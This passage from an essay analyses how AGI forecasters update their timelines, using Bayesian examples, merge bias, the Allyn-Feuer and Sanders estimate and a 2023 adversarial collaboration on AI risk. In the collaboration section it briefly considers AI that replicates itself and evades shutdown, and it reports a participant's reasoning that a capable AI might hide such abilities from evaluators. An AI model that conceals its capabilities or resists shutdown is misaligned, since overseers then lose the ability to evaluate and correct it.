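The boldest shared prediction was that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. By late 2026, leading models were proving famous theorems. If mathematics counts as science, the prediction failed more than two years before its deadline. It could still stand if a discovery isn't independent when people choose the problem, but that standard would also exclude the work of many doctoral students. The prediction may still hold for experimental science. Models did poorly when Epoch asked them to invent a training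 method, and laboratory experiments need equipment and time as well as ideas.

### How a worldview absorbs a surprise

Both sides can accept such a failure without giving up much, for a reason the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906. An experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because physicists also need assumptions about the instruments and surrounding conditions to derive a prediction. When the prediction fails, they can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

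Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, described in 1970 how scientists use this freedom. Members of a research programme refuse to give up its "hard core", but revise a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions when predictions fail. In the 1840s, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that all the planets were known. He calculated where an unseen planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody could find it, and Einstein's new theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Lakatos judged a programme by whether its revisions lead to successful new predictions.

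The core claim of AI 2027 is that automated research will lead quickly to superintelligence. Its forecast dates have since moved both earlier and later, but that claim doesn't depend on them. The core claim of Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology is that there is a long path from a new capability to its effects, with barriers that lie outside the technology. Their expectations about benchmarks and autonomous agents are secondary and could be revised without giving up that claim.

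The psychologist Samuel Gershman used probability theory in *How to Never Be Wrong* (2019) to show that blaming an auxiliary assumption can be rational. It tends to be rational when a person was already less sure of that assumption than of the central belief.

Suppose that before GPT-5 came out, a forecaster was 70% sure of a central belief, that automated research would bring AGI within ten years. She was 50% sure of an auxiliary assumption, that a company's flagship model shows how far its research has got. She treated the two as independent. If both were true, she expected a big leap and put the chance of a disappointing release at 10%. Otherwise she put it at 70%. The release then disappointed her. To update, she multiplies each starting probability by the chance of disappointment and divides by the total, 49%:

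| | Before | Chance of disappointment | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 35% | 10% | 7% |
| Only the central belief true | 35% | 70% | 50% |
| Only the auxiliary true | 15% | 70% | 21% |
| Neither true | 15% | 70% | 21% |

Her confidence in the central belief falls from 70% to 57%, and her confidence in the auxiliary assumption falls from 50% to 29%. She can reasonably put most of the blame on the auxiliary assumption. If she had started out 90% sure of that assumption, her confidence in it would have fallen only to 78%, and her confidence in the central belief would have fallen to 35%.

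Repeated excuses of this kind should lower her confidence. Suppose two more releases disappoint her, and each time she blames a new auxiliary assumption that was as doubtful as the first. Her confidence in her central belief should fall to 43% and then to 30%. Each excuse may be reasonable, but if she is still 70% confident after three of them, she is evading the evidence. On the original numbers, a big leap would have raised her confidence to 82%, so she is also evading the evidence if she counts leaps as support but treats disappointments as irrelevant.

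An excuse should also lead to predictions of its own, as the Neptune hypothesis did. If GPT-5 was weak because OpenAI was concentrating on usability, stronger models should have followed fairly soon. They did, so that explanation proved right.

Narayanan and Kapoor can use a similar defence for the theorems. Their original argument for slow scientific progress was about knowledge that requires experiments on people or organisations, and proving a theorem requires none. They made this distinction before the theorems were proved, so it wasn't invented as an excuse, although they left it out of the joint statement. They would be evading the evidence if AI began to do successful drug research very quickly and they decided that this didn't count either.

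The two sides have responded less well to evidence in their dispute about how fast people are adopting AI. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Each side's reading depends on an assumption about which kind of use counts as adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that as more evidence comes out, both sides seem to grow more certain of their own reading. Different assumptions can justify some of this growing certainty, but the assumptions are open to doubt, and mixed evidence should make at least one side less sure of them.

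## Why settling one question often moves the date so little

A forecaster can keep her AGI date despite contrary evidence by blaming an auxiliary assumption. But she can also accept the answer to an important question and still rationally move her date very little. How far it should move depends on how the answers to different questions combine, which a few small models with invented numbers can illustrate.

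### Waiting for the last advance

Suppose AGI needs four advances: carrying out long projects reliably, learning on the job, judging its own work, and running cheaply enough. A forecaster expects each to arrive within 20 years, thinks every date in that period is equally likely, and treats the four as independent. Her median for each advance is 10 years. AGI arrives only when the last advance does, and the chance that all four have arrived within t years is (t/20)^4. This reaches 50% at 16.8 years, which is her median for AGI.

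If somebody makes one of the advances today, the chance becomes (t/20)^3 and the median falls to 15.9 years. A breakthrough that she had expected to take a decade has brought AGI forward by 11 months. The same breakthrough would be worth far more if fewer advances were missing:

| Advances still missing | Median wait for AGI | Years saved by making one of them today |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.8 years | 0.9 |
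| 3 | 15.9 years | 1.7 |
| 2 | 14.1 years | 4.1 |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 |

An advance affects the date of AGI in proportion to its chance of being the last to arrive. Speeding it up by a month brings AGI forward by a month if everything else is already in place, and otherwise doesn't change the date. Each of the four advances has a 25% chance of being last, so speeding one up by a month brings AGI forward by about a week on average.

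The chances are rarely so equal. Suppose three of the advances will arrive within the next 10 years, but learning on the job could take anywhere up to 30. Learning on the job then has a 75% chance of arriving last, and the median for AGI is 15 years. Making any or all of the other three advances today would leave the median at 15 years, but solving learning on the job today would cut it to 7.9. Tadepalli argues this way in reply to METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, with data from other fields as the last thing to arrive.

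Bad news can move the date a lot, because one late advance is enough to delay AGI. If the forecaster with four equal advances found out that learning on the job would take exactly 30 years, her median would jump from 16.8 years to 30.

Project managers call the added delay "merge bias". *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a building that can't open until it has passed an electrical test and a plumbing test. If each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%, and a third such test lowers it to 22%. In one of its case studies, 57 tasks led into the delivery milestone for a Coast Guard ship. If those tasks had been independent, each would have needed a 98.8% chance of finishing on time for the milestone to have a 50% chance of being met on time.

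Forecasters make the same mistake if they estimate a date for each missing ability and then quote a typical date. In the example with four equal advances, they would say 10 years when their own beliefs imply 16.8. The gap shrinks if the advances tend to arrive together, for instance because the same research produces all of them. If they always arrived together, the median would be 10 years.

### Premises that all have to be true

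People also argue about the chance of AGI by a fixed year, such as 2035. Suppose AGI by that year requires five independent premises to be true, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance. The chance that all five are true is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If she becomes certain of one, the chance rises only to about 13%. She would have to become certain of four of the five before her forecast passed 50%.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of five premises is 59% sure that all of them hold. Becoming certain of one premise raises this to 66%, while dropping from 90% to 60% on one lowers it to 39%. Confirming a premise divides the joint probability by that premise's earlier probability, and dividing by 0.9 raises it only a little, whereas refuting a premise takes it to zero.

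A short timeline that rests on a chain of premises is therefore more fragile than it looks from day to day. Someone who holds it expects most of the premises to be confirmed, so most news will support her view and change her date only slightly, but the rare finding that a premise is false will change it a lot. The case for reaching AGI by scaling has roughly this form, although not every premise is essential, since better algorithms could make up for a slowdown in chips.

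### Several routes to the same result

Other people with short timelines think AGI needs only one of several routes to work. It might come from larger language models, a new learning method like the one Richard Sutton is looking for, or an idea that automated researchers find. If each route has an independent 50% chance of succeeding by 2035, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5^3, or about 88%. If one route is ruled out, the chance is still 75%.

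The effect on the median date is also small. If each of three routes will succeed within the next 20 years, with every date equally likely, the median time to the first success is 4.1 years. It rises to 5.9 years if one route closes. A success on any route, however, would settle the date, because the others would no longer be needed.

These two ways of thinking can make a debate frustrating for both sides. A sceptic who relies on the five premises, each at 60%, gives AGI by 2035 an 8% chance, while an optimist who relies on the three routes gives it 88%. Suppose the sceptic concedes that one of her premises is certainly true, and the optimist concedes that one of his routes is closed. Their estimates move to 13% and 75%. Each has made an important concession, but they are still 62 points apart.

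The optimist's three routes may not be independent, because they all need chips, money and permission. A collapse in investment or a worldwide ban could close all three at once. Settling a question about one of these shared needs could therefore move his date much more than the failure of language models would.

### A test on a working forecast

People can measure these effects in a real forecasting model by changing one input at a time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does this with Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa's model has eight parameters, and its median date for AI doing 99% of AI research and development work is in 2032.

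Most of the parameters barely affect that date. For example, economists dispute how much research depends on labour and how much on computation, but the answer makes little difference. In the model, both grow fast, with AI supplying the extra labour, so research speeds up whichever matters more.

Two parameters matter more. The first is how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and even a pessimistic value moves the date only to 2034. The second is how much more efficient software has to become before AI can take over more of the work. It delays the date to 2036 only if going from half of the tasks to 73% takes more than a 37-fold efficiency gain. Kwa concludes that the date would fall after 2036 only if both parameters were unfavourable.

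The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and Kwa found that one of them could move its date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier or harder than the one before, and small differences compound over successive doublings. Ten doublings of four months each take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the previous one, the total falls to 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, it rises to 64. Halving the estimate of today's time horizon would add only about four months.

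So a single answer can move a date by decades if it affects every later step. Kwa left this parameter out because he thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to pin down. That is sensible, but his date is stable partly because he removed the input that would have moved it most. His ranges for the remaining parameters are also educated guesses. He expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless somebody deliberately slows progress or it "hits a wall", by which he means that computation and the research workforce grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies find no new way to turn spending into better models. Changing one parameter at a time can't show what would happen if all of these went wrong together.

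### When one belief lies behind the others

The forecasters above treated their premises as independent, but people often hold a set of beliefs because of one underlying view. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of a "fast" worldview and gives a "slow" one the other 10%. If either worldview is right, each of its beliefs is 90% likely to be true and each of the other's is 10% likely. Her confidence in any one of the fast beliefs is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

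She now learns for certain that one of those beliefs is false. Beforehand, there was a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the fast worldview was right but this belief was false, and also a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) that the slow worldview was right and this belief was false. The two worldviews are therefore now equally likely, and her confidence in each of her other fast beliefs falls from 82% to 50%. If the beliefs had been independent, it would have stayed at 82%.

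When the beliefs in a bundle share a real common cause, a decisive answer about one therefore affects the others. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that their errors would come together, a clear refutation of one of their main beliefs should weaken the others. Confirming a belief has a much smaller effect. If the forecaster had learned that one of her beliefs was certainly true, her confidence in the others would have risen only from 82% to 89%.

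But evidence about AGI is seldom decisive. Suppose she sees evidence, such as a disappointing result on a test she only half trusts, that is twice as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. Her confidence in that belief drops from 82% to 69%, and her confidence in the others drops only to 77%.

Her forecast moves in the same way. Suppose the fast worldview gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance, the slow one gives it 10%, and the disputed belief affects her forecast only by changing how likely she thinks each worldview is. She starts at 64%. A decisive refutation of the belief would take her to 40%, but the weak evidence takes her only to 60%. This could explain much of the stability in people's forecasts without any failure of reasoning.

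If someone hasn't changed their view after a long run of evidence mildly against it, the weakness of each piece isn't enough to explain why. Four independent pieces of evidence of the same strength, each against a different belief, would lower her confidence in any remaining belief to 50%, as far as one decisive refutation would.

### Ten steps and a total of 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for essays that might change its view of AI. Their forecast is built almost entirely from premises that all have to be true. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI, which doesn't have to do physical work and is allowed to cost five times as much as a person.

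They listed ten steps and estimated the probability of each by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones succeed. The last column below is a calculation from their figures, and gives the total if everyone became certain of that step and nothing else changed:

| Step | Probability | Total if it were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.7% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 1.0% |
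| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a person | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 0.7% |
| A massive increase in chips and power | 46% | 0.9% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.6% |
| No derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.6% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.4% |

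The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Settling any one question would raise that to 2.5% at most. Even with proof that the algorithms, the fast learning and the low running costs would all arrive in time, someone who accepts the other seven estimates would still give transformative AGI by 2043 only a 10% chance.

The estimate is much more sensitive to a general shift in optimism. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%. Raising that mean to 79% would give a total of 10%, and raising it to 93% would give 50%. They put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, which corresponds to an average of 91% per step if the same ten steps are needed. They don't think any step is close to impossible, and their figure for 2043 is low because it combines moderate doubts about meeting the deadline at each of the ten steps.

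### Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticised this style of forecasting seven years earlier. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. In a 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky pointed out that Trump had already passed four of them. Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

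Yudkowsky named the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy" and described three errors that usually produce it. People multiply the probabilities of the stages without properly assuming, for each one, that the earlier stages have succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching the result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can make anything look unlikely.

The worldview model shows how large the error over earlier stages can be. Take a sceptic who gives the fast worldview only a 10% chance. Her confidence in each of its beliefs is 18%. If AGI by some date requires five of them and she multiplies five 18% chances together, she gets 0.02%. But if one fast belief turned out to be true, she would have to take the fast worldview more seriously, and her confidence in the next belief would rise to 50%. It would be 82% after two true beliefs, 89% after three and 90% after four.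 Multiplying 18%, 50%, 82%, 89% and 90% gives 5.9%, about 300 times as much, even though her opinions are the same in both calculations.

This error is hard to avoid even for people who know about it. Yudkowsky suggests that people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

Calling the method a fallacy goes too far, though. Multiplying conditional probabilities is a basic rule of probability, and it gives the right answer if the inputs are right. Yudkowsky's harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted more examples of how the method had performed before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter on the post recalled that top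 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. The label also lets critics dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it, as several readers complained.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided the crudest version of the error. They made each probability conditional on success at the earlier steps, and say their forecast for chip production would otherwise have been far below 46%. They also counted a war as a derailment only if it delayed transformative AGI past 2043. The short deadline gives them some reason for caution at the later steps, because if the algorithms arrived in 2038, only five years would remain to train AI for every job and build the robots and chip factories.

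Even so, they don't seem to have adjusted some of their numbers enough for the earlier successes. Their estimate of the risk from war depends largely on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Taiwan would probably matter less if chip production had already expanded massively, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have accepted that their figure may be too high for this reason.

They also listed five kinds of event that could delay AGI but none that could hasten it. An arms race or an investment boom could hasten it, as could an early AGI that is too expensive for most jobs but good at designing its cheaper successor. Even unlikely events of this kind matter when the total is as low as 0.4%. If they had a combined 3% chance of bringing transformative AGI by 2043, the total would be 3.4%, more than eight times as high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have since conceded that including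 such events is reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

A more important weakness is that the steps share a cause. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, it should help find the algorithms, make learning faster and lower running costs, and it might also help with robots and chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would improve itself quickly, so this one question affects several rows of their table. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is evidence against that doubt. If it moved a reader halfway to certainty on each of the first three steps, the total would rise to 3.4%, which is higher than it would be if the reader became certain of any one step.

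The length of the list is not good evidence either. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson forecast AGI using little more than the amount of effort put into AI research and its failure to produce AGI by the end of 2020. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person at no greater cost, and his central estimate was an 8% chance by 2036. He also tried a version in which researchers had to reach several separate goals, which made AGI less likely in the early decades of the field but gave similar figures for 2036, because his model didn't assume that all the goals were still ahead. A long list of steps should lower a forecast only if there is reason to think most of them remain to be done.

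An estimate below 1% was therefore much too confident, even in 2023. But replacing the low numbers with cautious ones doesn't produce a short timeline. If every technical step after the algorithms moved halfway to certainty, the total would still be only about 5%, because many moderate doubts would remain. The five risks of derailment alone cut the total by more than 60%. A critic who thinks the right answer is 50% has to reject the whole picture of slow progress with separate obstacles, not just the estimate for a single step.

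## Searching for decisive questions: the adversarial collaboration on AI risk

If people disagree because they expect different answers to some important question, researchers should be able to find that question by asking each person how far the answer would move their forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, two years before the CSET workshop. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

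The disputed forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. That chance depends partly on when AGI arrives, but also on whether AI would have dangerous goals and whether people could control it. The study therefore can't show how much the answer to any question would change someone's forecast of when AGI will arrive. But its method would also work for AGI dates. The sceptics' reasons for doubting the danger also included familiar reasons for long timelines, such as slow adoption and the need for new breakthroughs.

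### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

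The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited how governments and the public were reacting to AI after the release of GPT-4. One sceptic raised their forecast tenfold for a good reason that required no new evidence. This person saw a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and realised that it must already be too low.

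Researchers who take part in adversarial collaborations in their own fields usually don't report a simple change of mind either. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting gap. The two sides might not have understood each other, they might expect different things by 2030, they might expect different things later, or they might have deeper disagreements that go beyond AI.

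### Did the two sides understand each other?

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups gave similar accounts of each side's case. For instance, both said the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that the disagreement was not due to misunderstanding, although in their conclusion they call it strong evidence.

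A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because the sceptics argued the reverse, that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out. People who multiply probabilities along these two chains will get very different answers. At least one sceptic had heard the missing argument in a video call, so he may have understood it but not thought it one of the best.

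### Measuring what a question is worth

To test the second explanation, Rosenberg and colleagues needed to measure how much a question mattered. They call the catastrophe U and a possible crux C. Each participant estimated P(U), P(C), and P(U|C), the chance of catastrophe if C happens. Together these imply the chance of catastrophe if C doesn't happen.

The **value of information** is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve her log score, which is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened:

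VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It is the expected gain from forecasting p instead of q when p is right.

The **value of discrimination** is how much the answer to a question should reduce two people's disagreement on average. Their disagreement is D(p, q) + D(q, p), where p and q are their forecasts. Since they may disagree about how likely C is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive value marks a convergent crux, and a negative value marks a divergent one, whose answer should leave them further apart.

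For example, Yael, a concerned participant, and Blake, a sceptic (both aliases), forecast whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. Yael gave this a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%.

| | Now | If evaluators find these abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
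| Yael's risk forecast | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake's risk forecast | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Disagreement, by the formula | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

For Yael, the value of information is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032, using logarithms to base 10. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.234 to her, so this question is worth about 1.4% of the maximum. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data and code, a question is worth nothing to a sceptic called Eve. She gave a 15% chance to a certain pattern of severe cyberattacks, but her risk forecast was 3% whether or not it happened.

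The pair's combined chance of a positive finding is 22%, so their expected disagreement afterwards is 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401, or about 0.466, roughly 5% less than now. The expected gap shrinks by about one percentage point.

The gap would widen if evaluators found the abilities. The expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which they don't and Yael becomes less worried. It also depends on Yael and Blake disagreeing about how likely that finding is. A consistent forecaster can't expect her own forecast to move in a known direction. It follows from the formula that if two people give C the same probability, neither can expect learning the answer to bring them closer, so a convergent crux has to be something on which the two sides make different predictions.

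### Which questions mattered by 2030

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers tested the most promising, mostly with ten-minute forecasts. The question about self-replication was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions. For the median pair, it should close only about 5% of the gap. Different expectations about 2030 therefore explain little of the disagreement, at least on any single question in the study.

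The next table shows what some of the questions were worth to the median member of each group, as a share of the most that any question could be worth to that person:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
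| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 0.48% | 0% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 0.29% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0% | 0% |

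The two groups' best questions hardly overlap, so research that settled one side's doubts might not settle the other's. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants assumed that if people whose reasoning they trust had changed their minds, there must be convincing new evidence, and not mainly because of deference. But such a question is of little practical use as a crux, because it leaves open what the evidence would be.

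Economic growth and many measures of AI's abilities were surprisingly weak cruxes. Participants learned little from growth of 4% because the United States had managed it in the late 1990s without advanced AI. Both groups thought it unlikely that AI would solve one of the listed mathematics problems by 2030, so a solution would have surprised them. Yet the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved one and 24% if it didn't. News that reasonably shortens someone's AGI timeline may therefore barely change their estimate of the danger, and a weak crux in this study could be a strong one for AGI dates.

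The group medians also hide large differences between individuals. When Rosenberg and colleagues picked out the best question for each person, its value was 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. If evaluators found that AI could replicate itself, one concerned participant, Ume, would have cut a 60% risk forecast to 3%, reasoning that only a well-behaved AI would let evaluators see this ability, while others would have become more worried. The question's wording may explain some of these differences. A reader on LessWrong, where the Forecasting Research Institute also posted its summary, found the criteria confusing and thought that on one reading part of the test was much harder than the rest.

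### Explosive growth divides the groups but isn't a convergent crux

Participants also estimated the chance that, by 2070, the world's output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and the lowest forecast in the concerned group was higher than the highest among the sceptics. Across all 22 participants, these forecasts correlated with forecasts of catastrophe at 0.72.

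Participants disagreed about what explosive growth would mean for the risk, so that correlation alone doesn't show that growth was at the heart of the dispute. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Vincent, in the concerned group, put the risk at 60% with such growth and 14% without it, because AI powerful enough to transform the economy could also be powerful enough to destroy people. Stella, in the same group, put it at 1% with such growth and 20% without it. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so she took growth as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

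Learning the answer would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 5%. If the growth never came, Stella would become more worried and move further from the sceptics. The correlation is also higher than it would be in an ordinary sample, because the organisers recruited people from the two extremes. This is a clear case of two beliefs that are correlated across people, even though settling one wouldn't reduce disagreement about the other.

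### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

The groups came closer on some longer-term forecasts. In the table below, "powerful AI" means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to AGI. "Severe harm" means that AI causes extinction, halves the human population or leaves people in the typical country very dissatisfied with their lives.

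| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Powerful AI by 2100, but not widely deployed | 4% | 20% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Severe harm from 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm from 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No severe harm in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

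Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected something like AGI this century, but their dates for AI taking over from humans were 405 years apart. Three sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people and that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones. They were also five times as likely as the concerned group to think that powerful AI would exist but not be widely used. The concerned group expected AI to move quickly from matching people to far surpassing them. A person can therefore expect AGI within decades and still think AI will take far longer to become dominant.

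The groups' agreement about powerful AI doesn't show that they agreed about when it would arrive. The 2100 deadline was 77 years away, which is too distant to reveal most disagreements about AGI dates. For example, one person could have a median of 2035 and another a median of 2080, and both could give powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues found substantial evidence for their third explanation, that the groups disagree about the long term. The sceptics seem to expect much of the same trouble, but later. However, the groups' similar total risk estimates for 1,000 years make them look closer than they are. For the period before 2100, the concerned group worried mostly about extinction and the sceptics about lesser harms. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was about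 0.02%.

### Different ways of reasoning

The fourth explanation was that the groups have fundamentally different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

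The study didn't ask participants to forecast unrelated subjects, so it doesn't establish that these differences extend beyond AI. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that trusting long arguments only when they concern AI would be special pleading, not a worldview. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who can point to the historical record. If so, the concerned group's style of argument may result from their conclusion rather than cause it. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why the groups reason differently.

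### Why no question was decisive

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a question that could settle a large disagreement probably doesn't exist, because if it did, people would already disagree less. This argument is persuasive for questions somebody could answer today, but weaker for questions about events in 2030. Two people might agree completely about what an event would mean and differ only about whether it will happen, so waiting would settle their dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which one question would remove 99% of a disagreement. The 22 participants found nothing like it in eight weeks, which is some evidence that their dispute isn't of this kind.

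The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how much they could expect to raise them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. People also often misjudge how they would react to new events. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet three had just lowered theirs because of policymakers' response to AI. The concerned group's median risk forecast if AI caused two escalating disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour.

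Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants how they would respond to several answers at once, or measure how the cruxes were correlated. If ten questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap. But if all ten reflected one common cause, the later answers might add almost nothing. The ranking of most questions is also uncertain because each side had only 11 people, although the top few stayed near the top when the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants.

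A similar study of AGI dates might well find stronger cruxes. By 2030, only about a tenth of the time between the 2023 study and 2100 will have passed, so much that bears on the risk will still be unknown. But for someone whose median date for AGI is 2033, about seven of the ten years between the study and that date will have passed.

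## Forecasters who changed their dates, and what changed them

The participants in the 2023 study had to guess how future events would change their minds. Some AGI forecasters have published dates for long enough to show what led them to revise those dates.

The AI Futures Project has kept one of the fullest records of changed forecasts. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Daniel Kokotajlo's AGI medians since 2018 and Eli Lifland's since 2021, often with the reason for a change. The project uses AGI to mean roughly TED-AI, and it had to reconstruct some of the early figures from looser statements.

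| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | 4 |

Kokotajlo's largest change came before the period in the table and was larger than all his later ones combined. His median was about 2070 in 2018 and about 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 he gave even odds that a "point of no return" would come by 2030. The list doesn't include a reason for this change.

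In 2021, Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety are selected for believing in them. A year later he brought his median forward by ten years, saying that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, in competition mathematics and general knowledge. In mid-2024 he moved from 2038 to 2035, which he thought was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. He may have heard good arguments from them or simply absorbed their opinion.

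### Later dates in 2025

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved almost three years later and Lifland's moved about four. Kokotajlo said events were running somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland's reasons had more to do with modelling. He added two years in July after the group corrected errors in its old model and after evidence appeared that AI tools had slowed some programmers. He added two more in November because of early results from a new model.

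AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A significant part of the difference came from the group now expecting AI to speed up AI research less in the period before it could do all the coding. So rethinking how research automation works seems to have affected Lifland's date more than anything new that AI had done or failed to do.

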